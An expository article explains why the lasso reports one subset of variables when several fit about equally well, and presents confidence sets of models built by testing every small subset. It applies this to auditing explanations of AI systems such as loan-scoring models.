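# Confidence sets of models and single lasso selections in the auditing of AI explanations

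## Sparse explanations and the question of how many fit

A confidence set of models is a list of every small group of variables that a statistical test does not reject as an explanation of some outcome. Statisticians proposed it for studies, common in genetics, in which researchers measure thousands of variables on a few hundred people or fewer and want to know which ones matter. Researchers usually run a variable-selection method, most often the lasso, and publish the single group it selects. Other groups, sometimes with almost no variables in common, may fit the data about as well. People who explain the behaviour of AI systems also tend to offer one short account, such as "the model refused the loan because of income and existing debt". Checking only that account does not show how many others would have passed the same check.

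### Regression and sparse models

Regression fits an equation that relates an outcome, called the response, to measured quantities that might explain it, called the explanatory variables. In a linear regression, each explanatory variable has a coefficient, which is the amount the predicted response changes when that variable increases by one unit and the others stay fixed. The standard way to choose the coefficients is least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and observed responses.

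Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, give a worked case with a single explanatory variable. Their data come from Portuguese schools, which grade from 0 to 20, and least squares gives

predicted mathematics grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55).

The average grade in Portuguese is 12.55, and a student with that grade has a predicted mathematics grade of 10.46. The prediction rises by about three quarters of a point for each additional point in Portuguese.

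The school data hold 32 attributes per student, few enough to put into one equation. By contrast, a genetic study described by Cox (2017) in *Statistical science* had just over 100 patients and measurements on tens of thousands of genes. When variables outnumber people, infinitely many choices of coefficients fit the data perfectly, and least squares cannot distinguish between them. Researchers therefore assume sparsity, meaning that the great majority of the variables have no effect on the response. Battey and Cox (2018), in *Large numbers of explanatory variables*, call the few that do have an effect signal variables and the rest noise variables. A sparse model is a regression that uses only a few of the available variables. Only the choice of variables matters here, so a model can be identified with its subset, whatever the coefficients. For example, {age, Portuguese grade} is one model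 and {age, parents' education} is another.

Requiring a sparse model narrows the choice but can still leave many models that fit about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) pointed out that 30 variables give about 140,000 subsets of five, and that generally many of these come within 1% of the best subset's squared error. He wrote out three equations to show what such near-ties can look like. The first uses variables 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27, the second uses 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22, and the third uses 2, 7, 8, 11 and 28. No variable appears in all three, and only variable 8 appears in two, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one and −13.2 in the other. The same problem can occur with neural networks. Breiman trained a small one 100 times on the same simple data, changing only the random starting weights, and reached 32 distinct solutions with about the same error on test data.

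### Predicting an outcome and understanding it

How much these near-ties matter depends on what the model is for. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, defines predictive modelling as the use of a model to predict new or future observations, and explanatory modelling as the use of a model to test causal explanations. She traces part of the difference to a standard breakdown of the expected squared error of a prediction:

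expected error = variance of the response + bias² + estimation variance.

Prediction error has three sources: the variance of the response, which remains even with a perfect model; bias, which comes from getting the model wrong; and estimation variance, which comes from fitting the model on a limited sample. A forecaster wants the total error to be small, while someone testing a theory wants the bias to be low. The forecaster may do well to drop a real but weak cause if estimating its coefficient would add more variance than dropping it would add bias. A wrong model can therefore sometimes predict better than the correct one, so predictive success is poor evidence that a model includes the right variables.

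Lewis and Battey (2023), in *Cox reduction and confidence sets of models*, use a small simulation to show that the lasso can select one model when several fit the data. They generated 100 observations on 25 explanatory variables. Variables 1 and 2 each had a coefficient of 1, and the other 23 had no effect. Variables 1, 2 and 3 were near-copies of one another, with pairwise correlations of 0.99. The lasso selected only variable 2. Lewis and Battey then tested every subset of the three near-copies against the full 25-variable model, and four were not rejected at the 1% level: {2}, {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. The fitted values from each had a correlation of at least 0.97 with those from the full model.

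A forecaster could use any of the four subsets. A scientist who wants to know which variables have an effect, and who sees only the lasso's answer, would miss variable 1, whose effect is exactly as strong as that of variable 2. The list of four contains the true pair, but it doesn't identify it, and two of the subsets include variable 3, which has no effect. The example shows that the lasso can omit a signal variable without any indication in its output. Lewis and Battey built it so that the three variables would be indistinguishable, so it is not evidence of how often this happens in real data.

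### From a range of numbers to a list of models

A significance test starts from a hypothesis, for instance that the slope linking the two school grades is zero. The analyst computes a test statistic, which measures how far the data lie from what the hypothesis predicts. The P value is the probability of a statistic at least that large if the hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were correct. If the P value is at or below a cut-off fixed in advance, often 0.05, the analyst rejects the hypothesis. Failing to reject the hypothesis does not show that it is true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that data which are unremarkable under one hypothesis may be just as unremarkable under many others.

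An analyst can test every possible slope, not only zero, and keep those with a P value above 0.05. The slopes that are kept form the 95% confidence interval. For the school grades it runs from 0.63 to 0.91, so it includes a slope of 0.7 but excludes 0.5 and zero. If the assumptions hold, 95% of the intervals built this way over many repeated samples contain the true slope. Statisticians call this probability coverage. It describes the procedure, but many people misread it as the probability that the true slope lies between 0.63 and 0.91 in particular. A systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found that such misunderstandings were still common, with a high proportion of respondents overstating how certain they could be that the interval held the true value.

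A confidence set of models applies the same reasoning to subsets of variables instead of numbers. The analyst tests each small subset against a larger, encompassing model and keeps every subset that the test does not reject. If the tests are run at the 5% level, their assumptions hold and the sample is large enough, the set contains the true sparse model in about 95% of repeated samples. The warning from Greenland and colleagues also applies. A subset may be in the set because it is right or because there are too few data to rule it out, so a long list can be a sign of a weak study.

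A confidence set of models is only partly like a confidence interval. A reader who sees only the estimate of 0.77 can at least suppose that the truth lies near it, because numbers have an order. Subsets of variables don't, so nothing about variables 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27 would lead a reader to think of 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22. A reader who gets one model without its rivals is therefore worse off than one who gets an estimate without its interval. The set can also be empty, which Battey, García Rasines and Tang (2025), in *Post-reduction inference for confidence sets of models*, note happens when no sparse model is compatible with the data. An empty set suggests that no short explanation in terms of those variables will do. Simply picking the best-fitting small subset would not reveal this, because it always produces a subset to report.

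### Where the proposal came from

Confidence sets of models start from the observation that several small combinations of variables are often compatible with the same data. The British statistician David Cox noted this in 1968 and, as Battey and colleagues recount, returned to it in publications of 1974, 1989 and 1995. Robert Tibshirani published the lasso in 1996, and it became the most widely used algorithm for selecting variables. Its popularity made reporting a single model more common just as genetics was producing data sets with thousands of candidate variables.

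In 2017, Cox and Heather Battey, a statistician at Imperial College London, proposed an alternative in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, in a paper titled *Large numbers of explanatory variables, a semi-descriptive analysis*. They call the lasso a powerful method but object that it ends in a single model and leaves open whether other sparse choices would fit virtually equally well. They aim to find all the simple models that are about equally effective and to leave the detailed interpretation to people who know the particular study. Their method begins with a very large number of separate analyses, so that each variable is considered alongside many others. They describe its emphasis as strongly exploratory.

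In a lecture published the same summer, Cox said that one model may be fine for prediction, but that forcing a single answer is misleading when several different ones fit almost equally well. Choosing among them, he said, takes expert knowledge or further experiments. He wanted "in some sense a confidence set" of the simple models that fit adequately. The qualifier "in some sense" matters because Battey and Cox wrote a year later that they did not aim to attach a confidence coefficient to any specific analysis. In *Large numbers of explanatory variables*, a talk given in Cambridge, Battey (2018) described the aim as "essentially" a confidence set of models. Coverage guarantees became a central concern of the later papers.

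Several epidemiologists have adopted Cox and Battey's screening step for reducing the number of variables, but Battey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the confidence set itself, which they consider more important, was "yet to gain traction". They grant that a set is less appealing at first glance than a single model, but argue that it "conveys more honestly the information in the data".

### Auditing an explanation of an AI system

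In an audit of an AI explanation, someone other than whoever offered the explanation checks whether the stated reason for a system's behaviour holds. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim is true, and "audit" to mean a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party. The paper covers the safety and security practices of whole companies, but its recommendation that auditors be able to set their own metrics and criteria applies directly to explanations, because a company that chooses both the explanation and the test can choose a test that the explanation passes.

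*Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) describes a small audit of this kind. The audit compared claims that Lita, an AI companion with a memory, made about itself with users' judgements, logs of what the system wrote to memory, and the deployed source code. It then judged each claim supported, contradicted or unresolved. The procedure assesses claims one at a time, so a verdict of "supported" does not show whether a different account of the same behaviour would have earned the same verdict from the same records.

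An auditor comparing rival explanations first has to know what each one explains. Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applicants. An auditor might ask which variables drive defaults in the world, for example whether people with many open accounts fail to repay more often. A second question is which inputs drive the model's scores, for example whether an applicant's score would change if only the number of accounts changed. A third is which internal parts of the model turn the number of accounts into a score. People easily confuse these questions because the answer to any of them can be "the number of open accounts matters".

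Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show how much answers about the world and answers about the model can differ. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing the credit for a prediction among the inputs. One version breaks the correlations between inputs to see what the model does with each, and the other keeps them. From survey data on 25,535 people, they fitted a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, deliberately leaving out body mass index. The version that breaks the correlations gave body mass index no credit. The version that keeps them gave it some because it correlates with inputs the model did use.

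Chen and colleagues do not think either version is wrong. In a test on real loan data, they replaced the values of each applicant's most-credited features with averages, and the predicted risk of default fell much further when the credit came from the version that breaks correlations. An applicant who wants to know what would change the bank's score needs that version. In another test, they took gene measurements from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, and fitted a lasso model. The version that keeps correlations recovered more of the 40, because the lasso tends to select a few genes from a correlated group and leave out the rest. A biologist would want to know about the omitted genes, while an auditor of the lasso model would want to know that the model does not use them.

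Freiesleben and colleagues make the same distinction between auditing a model and learning about the world through it, and add that the two call for opposite attitudes. The auditor distrusts the model and checks it against known facts or norms, while the scientist has come to trust it enough to learn from it. The distinction also matters in practice when someone has no access to the model. *ExplainerPFN* (2026), which presents a way to estimate the importance of inputs in that setting, acknowledges that explanations made there can only be true to the data. An outsider who cannot run the bank's model on altered applications cannot say what drives its scores.

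Even with that access, an auditor has to be careful with the word "drives". According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), most methods that assign credit to inputs compute associations relative to a reference distribution. These associations are causal only under assumptions that people rarely state and that hold even less often.

The question about internal parts is harder to pose. In the school example, Freiesleben and colleagues replaced the one-variable equation with a neural network that used every available attribute, and the mean squared error on test data fell from 16.0 to 8.9. Anyone could state what the equation's slope of 0.77 meant, but a single weight in the network has no meaning on its own, since its effect on the predicted grade may be positive, negative or nil depending on all the other weights. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI,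 and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats attribution to inputs and attribution to components as separate problems, and allows components to be defined in various ways, such as neurons. Someone therefore has to decide what a network's components are before selecting among them, whereas a regression starts from a fixed list of variables, the columns of a data table.

Cox and Battey were concerned with questions about the world, but more than one short explanation can also fit a model's scores or its inner workings. Suppose the bank tells a rejected applicant that three inputs decided the case, and an auditor's check confirms it. The auditor then tries other sets of three inputs and finds four more that pass. If the bank reports only the first set, the applicant doesn't learn about the other four, though each might have led them to change something different.

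## How the lasso arrives at one selection

The lasso reports one subset of variables because it solves a minimization problem that almost always has exactly one solution. If b₁, b₂, …, bₚ are the coefficients of the p explanatory variables, the lasso chooses the values that minimize

½ × (sum of squared errors) + λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₚ|).

The lasso chooses coefficients by minimizing the sum of two terms. The first is the squared error used in ordinary least squares. The second is the total absolute size of the coefficients multiplied by a penalty weight, λ. At λ = 0 the lasso is the same as least squares, and at a large enough λ every coefficient is zero. In between, some coefficients are zero, and the variables with nonzero coefficients are the lasso's selection.

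### Why some coefficients are exactly zero

The reason the lasso sets some coefficients to zero is easiest to see when the explanatory variables are uncorrelated. Suppose that each variable has mean zero and that its squared values add up to one. The lasso then sets each coefficient separately, to the value b that minimizes ½(z − b)² + λ|b|, where z is the least squares coefficient.

Take a positive z and start from b = 0. Raising b slightly reduces the first term at the rate z and increases the penalty at the rate λ. If z is smaller than λ, the move costs more than it gains, so b stays at zero. If z is larger, b rises until the two rates balance, at b = z − λ. Negative values work the same way, which gives the soft-thresholding formula:

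b = z − λ if z > λ; b = z + λ if z < −λ; b = 0 otherwise.

A penalty on the squared coefficient, ½λb², would not produce zeros, because its rate of increase is itself zero at b = 0. It gives b = z/(1 + λ), which shrinks every coefficient and removes none. For three variables with least-squares coefficients of 3, −1.2 and 0.4, the lasso gives:

| λ | First variable | Second variable | Third variable |
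|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −1.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The table, read from the bottom up, shows variables entering one at a time as λ falls. Statisticians call the sequence of solutions the lasso path.

With correlated variables there is no such simple formula, but a similar balance holds. A variable's inner product with the residuals is the sum, over all people, of each person's value on that variable times their residual, the part of the response that the model leaves unexplained. In a lasso solution, this inner product must equal λ in absolute value for every selected variable and be no larger than λ in absolute value for all the others (Ryan Tibshirani, 2012, *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*). A variable therefore stays out if the selected variables leave too little for it to explain.

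### Choosing the penalty weight

Analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation. They divide the people in the study into, say, ten groups, fit the lasso to nine of them at many values of λ, and measure the squared prediction error on the tenth. They repeat this with each group left out in turn and take the λ with the lowest average error.

This procedure tunes the lasso for prediction, and the best λ for prediction is usually too small for selection because λ both removes variables and shrinks the coefficients of those that remain. In the table, λ = 1 removes the third variable but also cuts the first coefficient from 3 to 2. If the first variable is signal and the third is noise, a forecaster may do better with a smaller λ, which restores most of the first coefficient and gives the third variable a small, nearly harmless one. The review *Least angle and ℓ₁ penalized regression* (2008) concludes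 that lasso models tend to contain the true variables along with some noise variables.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, used real measurements from 115 samples of a bacterium, with the activity of 4,088 genes as explanatory variables and the rate of vitamin B2 production as the response. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so those 4,082 genes were noise by construction. The model chosen by cross-validation included 14 of the shuffled genes.

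### Two nearly identical variables

Suppose first that x₁ and x₂ are exact copies. The predictions then depend only on the sum b₁ + b₂. Coefficients of 3 and 0, of 1.5 and 1.5, or of 0 and 3 all give the same predictions and the same penalty, 3λ, so the lasso objective is equal for all three. In general, as Tibshirani shows, the problem has either one solution or infinitely many. All solutions have the same fitted values and total penalty, but they may select different variables. In one of his examples, two algorithms ran on the same data with the same λ, and one selected variables 1, 2, 3 and 4 while the other selected only 1, 2 and 3.

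Exact ties are rare in practice. Tibshirani also shows that if the explanatory variables come from a continuous distribution, the solution is unique with probability one. But a unique solution can be only slightly better than the alternatives.

Suppose x₁ and x₂, scaled as before, have a correlation of 0.99 and inner products with the response of 5.00 and 4.96. At λ = 2 the lasso gives b₁ = 5.00 − 2 = 3 and b₂ = 0. The coefficient b₂ is zero because the inner product of x₂ with the residuals is 4.96 − 0.99 × 3 = 1.99, which is below 2. Compared with using neither variable, using x₁ alone lowers the lasso objective by 4.50, splitting the coefficient evenly between the two lowers it by 4.46, and using x₂ alone lowers it by 4.38. If the two inner products were swapped, the lasso would select x₂ and drop x₁.

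Sampling noise can easily reverse their order. If the errors in the response have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the two inner products has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.01), or about 0.14, which is more than three times the gap of 0.04. Suppose only x₁ has an effect, and a strong one, with a coefficient five times its standard error when x₁ is fitted alone. The expected gap is then 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, and x₂, the noise variable, enters the path first in about 36% of samples. Reducing that to about 2% would take roughly 32 times as many observations.

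The lasso's output does not show how close the decision was. The coefficients are 3 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and they would be the same if x₂ were instead uncorrelated with x₁ and had an inner product of 0.10 with the response. An auditor who sees only the coefficients cannot tell a variable that could have replaced x₁ from one that is almost unrelated to the response. In Lewis and Battey's simulation, the lasso dropped a real signal variable in favour of its near-copy for the same reason.

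Statisticians had long observed that the lasso tends to pick one variable from a highly correlated group, but Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, gave what they believe is the first precise statement with a proof. In their setting, the response depends on an unobserved quantity and, a little less strongly, on a variable that researchers measure directly. The data also contain two equally good proxies for the unobserved quantity. As the sample grows and the proxies become more accurate, the first variable to enter the lasso path is one of the proxies, each with probability approaching one half, and the second is the directly measured variable. The error in this approximation shrinks slowly, so the theorem describes very large samples, but in the calculation above the same thing happens in small ones.

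A forecaster loses little by this. The choice matters for prediction only if the two variables later stop moving together.

### When the lasso finds the true subset

The lasso can recover the true subset if the signal variables do not reproduce any noise variable too well. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, made this precise in what they call the irrepresentable condition. To check it for a noise variable, regress that variable on the signal variables. Keep the sign of each resulting coefficient if the corresponding signal variable raises the response, and reverse it if the signal variable lowers the response. Then add the coefficients up. The total must be less than 1 in absolute value for every noise variable. In matrix form,

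|C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁)| < 1,

where C₁₁ contains the correlations among the signal variables, C₂₁ contains those between the noise and signal variables, and β₁ contains the true coefficients of the signal variables.

Zhao and Yu proved that, for a fixed number of variables, the lasso cannot reliably find the true subset unless this condition holds. If the totals stay below 1 by a fixed margin and λ grows at a suitable rate, the probability of selecting the true subset approaches one as the sample grows. Under further assumptions, this remains true even when there are far more variables than observations.

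A noise variable that has a correlation of 0.99 with a single signal variable passes the test, since its total is 0.99, and with enough data the lasso would separate the two. A noise variable with much weaker correlations can fail. Let x₁ and x₂ be uncorrelated signal variables, each with a coefficient of 1, and let x₃ be a noise variable that has a correlation of 0.6 with each. Its total is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. Even if the response equals x₁ + x₂ with no error, x₃ has an inner product of 1.2 with it, while x₁ and x₂ have 1 each, so x₃ enters first. The lasso selects x₃ alone for λ from 0.7 up to 1.2, and all three variables for smaller positive values. No value of λ gives the true pair. If x₂ had a coefficient of −1 instead, the total would be zero and the lasso could find the pair.

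An analyst cannot check the condition directly, because it depends on which variables are the signal variables and on the signs of their effects. It is much stronger than good prediction requires, and *Quasi-Likelihood and/or Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (2012) describes it as "always rather strong" but essentially necessary for exact selection.

### Noise variables on the path

Noise variables can enter the lasso path early even when the variables are independent and the true effects are strong, a setting in which most researchers would expect the lasso to do well. In *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015) simulated 1,010 observations of 200 signal variables with a coefficient of 4 and 800 noise variables with a coefficient of 0, with errors of standard deviation 1. Ranking the variables by their least-squares coefficients would almost certainly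 put all 200 signal variables on top. Across 100 simulations of the lasso, an average of only about 32 signal variables entered the path before the first noise variable. Between 22 and 54 noise variables, depending on the run, entered before the last signal variable.

This happens because the lasso shrinks its coefficients. When it estimates an effect of 3 as 2, the missing part of the effect stays in the residuals. With dozens of strong variables, these missing parts add up and act like extra noise, and some noise variable will happen to correlate with them. Su and colleagues proved that the problem persists however strong the effects are, even without any errors in the response, provided that the signal variables remain a fixed fraction of all the variables as the number of variables grows.

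Studies with very few signal variables can escape it. Su (2017), in *When Is the First Spurious Variable Selected by Sequential Regression Procedures?*, found that with n observations, p independent variables and strong effects, the signal variables all tend to enter first as long as their number k is below about n/(2 log p). Beyond that limit, the position T of the first noise variable on the path follows

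log T ≈ √(2n log p / k) − n/(2k) + log(n/(2p log p)).

According to the formula, the lasso mistakenly selects its first noise variable earlier when there are more signal variables. With 2,000 observations of 1,800 variables, the first noise variable enters at about position 133 if there are 140 signal variables, and at about position 52 if there are 320.

For 100 people and 1,000 variables, the limit is about seven signal variables. Confidence sets of models are meant for cases with only a few signal variables, so this result matters less for them than correlation does. The limit is still not safe to rely on. Su and colleagues simulated a case right at the limit, with 250 observations and 18 signal variables among 1,000, and found that noise variables made up 13.4% of the selection on average by the time all 18 had been selected. Noise variables also entered earlier in their simulations with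 less idealized data.

Penalizing the number of variables instead of the size of their coefficients avoids shrinkage, and Su and colleagues proved that it can separate signal from noise almost perfectly when effects are strong enough. But finding the best solution means searching through subsets, which quickly becomes infeasible as the number of variables grows. The lasso is easier to compute because every local minimum of its objective is also a global minimum, and according to Zhao and Yu, computing the whole solution path takes about as much computation as one linear regression. That speed helps explain why Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, still count the lasso among the field's most prominent tools. They also caution that a method can estimate well without giving valid statements of uncertainty.

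### Rerunning the lasso

One way to look for rival subsets is to run the lasso on several hundred bootstrap samples. Each sample is a random draw, with replacement, of as many people as the study contains, so the data differ slightly from run to run. The result is a list of the selected subsets and how often each appeared. If x₁ and x₂ are near-copies, some runs will select x₁ and others x₂, which gives a reader more information than a single run.

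However, the frequencies show how often the lasso selects a subset, not whether the data are compatible with it. In the example where x₃ has a correlation of 0.6 with each of two signal variables, x₃ appears in essentially every selection if the errors are small relative to λ. The true pair never appears in the list, however many samples the analyst draws. Battey and colleagues rule out the bootstrapped lasso as a confidence set because noise variables tend to enter the path before the last signal variable, so the list lacks the required coverage. Their argument is weaker when the signal variables are few, strong and independent, but the example with x₃ shows that the list can miss the true model even when there are only two signal variables.

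*Model-Consistent Sparse Estimation through the Bootstrap* (Bach, 2009) used the same reruns to get a better single selection. If λ changes with the sample size at a particular rate, the lasso selects every signal variable with a probability approaching one, while each noise variable has some chance of entering. Bach therefore kept only the variables that appeared in every run, and proved that this intersection converges to the true subset as the sample grows. In a small sample where x₁ and x₂ replace each other from run to run, the intersection contains neither.

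Stability selection, the method of Meinshausen and Bühlmann, is less strict. It runs the lasso on many random halves of the data and keeps each variable whose selection frequency exceeds a threshold π at some λ in a chosen range. If the lasso selects q variables per half on average over that range, then

expected number of noise variables kept ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) × p).

With 4,088 genes, q = 20 and a threshold of 0.9, the bound is about 0.12. It assumes that the lasso does no worse than random guessing and that all noise variables are interchangeable in how the lasso selects them. Near-copies of a signal variable would violate the second assumption. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) bounds how many variables with a low chance of selection end up in the final set, which avoids having to define signal and noise. On the bacterial data, stability selection did better than the plain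 lasso path. The first four genes it chose were all among the six that Meinshausen and Bühlmann had left unshuffled.

Near-copies are a problem here too, because they split the selections between them. In the setting with two proxies, Faletto and Bien proved that each proxy's expected selection frequency approaches at most one half, while that of the less important, directly measured variable approaches one. A threshold above one half can then remove both proxies, and with them the strongest influence on the response. Faletto and Bien instead count how often the lasso selects at least one member of a correlated group. This works if the analyst can identify the groups, but it finds important groups, not rival subsets. Frequencies for single variables don't identify the subsets either, because two variables that each appear in half of the runs could be substitutes that never appear together,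 or they could always appear together.

### Adjusting for the selection

Another approach keeps the lasso's single selection and corrects the statistics computed from it. Ordinary confidence intervals are misleading after selection, because the analyst uses the same data to choose the variables and to measure their effects. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2013), in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso*, solved this problem for a fixed λ and normally distributed errors. They showed that all the responses leading to a given selection, with given signs for its coefficients, form a region with flat sides. Given that the data fell inside this region, the estimate of a coefficient follows a normal distribution cut off at known limits. Intervals based on that distribution have the stated coverage among the samples in which the lasso makes that selection.

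These intervals cover a coefficient in the selected model. Suppose again that only x₁ has an effect, with a coefficient of 5, and that the lasso selects its near-copy x₂. The best coefficient for x₂ in a model without x₁ is 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, and a 95% interval from this method would contain 4.95 in 95% of the samples where that selection occurs. In a model that includes x₁, the coefficient of x₂ is zero. The interval is correct for its target but does not show that x₁ was the better explanation. Battey and colleagues see this choice of target as the main difference from their own approach, whose target is the true model and does not depend on the data. Other methods use the lasso to build intervals for the coefficients of the true model. Lee and colleagues point out that those methods have to assume that the linear model is correct and sparse. Those methods also give a range for each coefficient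 instead of a list of subsets.

Knockoffs limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of noise variables among those selected. The analyst creates an artificial counterpart for each variable that has the same correlations with the other variables but no effect of its own on the response, and keeps only the variables that clearly outperform their counterparts. But the procedure still returns a single model, as Lewis and Battey note, and the false discovery rate measures only wrong inclusions. If x₁ and x₂ both had real effects and the procedure kept only x₁, omitting x₂ would not count as an error.

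## Testing every small subset

The lasso drops a variable that is nearly a copy of another and fits only slightly worse, and its output does not show how small the difference was. A confidence set of models avoids this by testing every small subset of variables separately. When there are few enough variables to fit into one regression, an analyst can build the whole confidence set with ordinary least squares.

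### Building the set

Suppose a study has n people and p variables, with p well below n. The encompassing model is then the regression on all p variables. Before testing, the analyst fixes the level of the test, α, often 1% or 5%, and the largest number of variables, k, that a subset may contain. The size limit greatly reduces the number of subsets to test. For example, 25 variables have more than 33 million subsets, but only 68,405 contain one to five variables.

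The analyst fits a regression to each of these subsets and records its residual sum of squares (RSS), the total squared difference between the observed and fitted responses. No subset can have a lower RSS than the encompassing model, which contains the same variables and more. The test has to establish whether the increase is larger than one would expect from leaving out noise variables. The F statistic measures this:

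F = [(RSS of subset − RSS of encompassing model) / d] ÷ [RSS of encompassing model / (n − p)],

where d is the number of variables that the subset leaves out. If those variables have no effect, the numerator and the denominator both estimate the variance of the errors, and F is usually close to 1. If some of them do have an effect, F tends to be larger. The test rejects the subset when F is above a cut-off c, the value that F would exceed with probability α if none of the omitted variables mattered. The confidence set of models is then

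M = {all subsets S with at most k variables for which F(S) ≤ c(S)}.

With 100 observations, 25 variables and a 1% level, the cut-off for a pair of variables is about 2.07, so a pair stays in the set unless its RSS is more than about 63% above that of the encompassing model. This margin is less generous than it looks, because the encompassing model's 23 extra noise variables lower its RSS a good deal by chance alone. Even the true pair's RSS is, on average, a little over 30% higher.

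An analyst can run the test by hand on x₁ and x₂, the two near-copies from the lasso calculation, whose inner products with the response were 5.00 and 4.96. The error variance is known to be 1, so the increase in RSS from omitting one variable can be compared directly with the 1% chi-squared cut-off of 6.63. Leaving out x₂ raises the RSS by 0.005 and leaving out x₁ raises it by 0.40, so {x₁}, {x₂} and {x₁, x₂} all stay in the confidence set. In the variant where x₂ is uncorrelated with x₁, leaving out x₁ raises the RSS by 25, so the test rejects {x₂} and the confidence set changes, although the lasso coefficients are the same.

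For regressions of other kinds, such as logistic regression for yes-or-no responses, analysts use the likelihood-ratio test. The likelihood is the probability, or probability density, that a model gives to the observed responses. The test statistic is

w = 2 × (log-likelihood of encompassing model − log-likelihood of subset),

and the cut-off comes from the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. Zheng, Ferrari and Yang, in *Model Selection Confidence Sets by Likelihood Ratio Testing*, develop this version, and *Model selection confidence sets for time series models* (2026) extends it to data such as electricity demand.

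### Why the true model usually stays in

The true model is in the set whenever its own test does not reject it. The variables that it leaves out have no effect, so the hypothesis under test is correct, and a test at level α rejects a correct hypothesis with probability α. Therefore

probability that M contains the true model = 1 − α.

The level needs no correction for the 68,405 tests, because coverage depends only on the test of the true model. The analyst does not need to know which test that is. A 1% error rate could produce hundreds of wrong rejections, but mistakes in the other tests change the length of the list, not the probability that the true model is on it.

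Every subset that contains all the signal variables plus some noise variables also omits no signal variable, so it too stays in the confidence set with probability 1 − α. If the true model is a pair among 25 variables and the size limit is five, there are 2,048 such subsets, counting the pair itself. At the 1% level, about 2,000 of them stay in the set on average, and subsets that miss a signal variable may add to these. Ferrari and Yang (2015) use the same definition in *Confidence Sets for Model Selection by F-Testing* and warn that the set is typically rather large unless there are few variables. They recommend paying special attention to its smallest members.

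The F-test gives exact coverage if the errors are independent and normally distributed with constant variance. *Model Class Selection* (2025) notes that the likelihood-ratio test is equivalent to the F-test in this setting, but only if the analyst takes the cut-off from the F distribution. The chi-squared cut-off is a large-sample approximation, and 100 observations of 25 variables are too few for it to be accurate. If the analyst estimates the error variance from the data, a nominal 1% test with that cut-off rejects the true pair in about 5% of samples. Approximations can also err in the other direction. *Model-Free Machine Learning and Inference in High-Dimensional Binary Classification via Repro Samples* (2025) builds sets for sparse logistic regression by a different method and describes them as conservative, meaning they contain the true model more often than the stated level requires.

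The argument also requires that a true sparse model exists and that the encompassing model contains all the signal variables. If nobody measured one of them, no subset on the list is the true model. The size limit must be at least the number of signal variables, because with three signal variables and a limit of two, the analyst never tests the true model. Lewis and Battey call this assumption uncheckable. Finally, the choice of encompassing model must not depend on the responses used for testing, but it does when researchers first screen thousands of variables on the same data.

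Strict sparsity is doubtful in many fields. If every variable has at least a slight effect, the true model contains all of them and exceeds any reasonable limit on subset size. The confidence set may still list small subsets, because a test on a few hundred people cannot detect slight effects. Its members are then the subsets that the data cannot distinguish from the encompassing model, and the statement about coverage no longer applies.

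### Three near-copies among 25 variables

In Lewis and Battey's simulation, variables 1, 2 and 3 were near-copies of one another, and only the first two affected the outcome. The errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, and every pair of variables other than the near-copies had a correlation of 0.5. With only 25 variables, they could run likelihood-ratio tests against all of them without screening first.

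How often the test rejects a subset depends on how much of the signal the subset misses. The signal is the response without its error, in this case x₁ + x₂. An analyst who knew the signal could regress it on the variables in the subset, square the residuals and add them up. Dividing by the error variance gives the noncentrality, written here as δ:

δ = (sum of squares of the signal that the subset cannot reproduce) / (error variance).

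In matrix form, δ = ‖(I − P)Xβ‖² / σ², where Xβ is the signal, P is the projection onto the span of the subset's variables and σ² is the error variance. When σ² is known, the test statistic has mean d + δ. A subset with δ = 0 passes with probability 1 − α, and the chance of rejection rises with δ.

The subset {2} reproduces x₂ exactly and x₁ almost exactly. After a regression of x₁ on x₂, the part of x₁ that remains has a variance of 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, which adds up to about 2 over 100 observations. The same calculation for all seven subsets gives:

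| Subset | Signal variables left out | Expected δ | Result in Lewis and Battey's sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | none | 0 | kept |
| {1, 2, 3} | none | 0 | kept |
| {2, 3} | 1 | 1.5 | kept |
| {1, 3} | 2 | 1.5 | rejected |
| {2} | 1 | 2 | kept |
| {1} | 2 | 2 | rejected |
| {3} | 1 and 2 | 6 | rejected |

All these values are small for a test of more than 20 omitted variables. If the error variance were known, the 1% test would reject a subset with δ = 2 in about 2% of samples and {3} in about 7%. So {3} would stay in the confidence set in more than 90% of samples, although it contains only a noise variable and neither of the two variables that produced the response.

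The three rejected subsets are the ones without variable 2. Since {1} has the same expected δ as {2}, the difference between them comes from this particular sample, in which the errors were probably correlated with variable 2 by chance. That would also explain why the lasso selected it. The chi-squared cut-off tends to reject too often, which may have contributed to the rejections. With another sample from the same simulation, the test could easily keep all seven subsets, so the list of four can change from sample to sample, as the end points of a confidence interval do.

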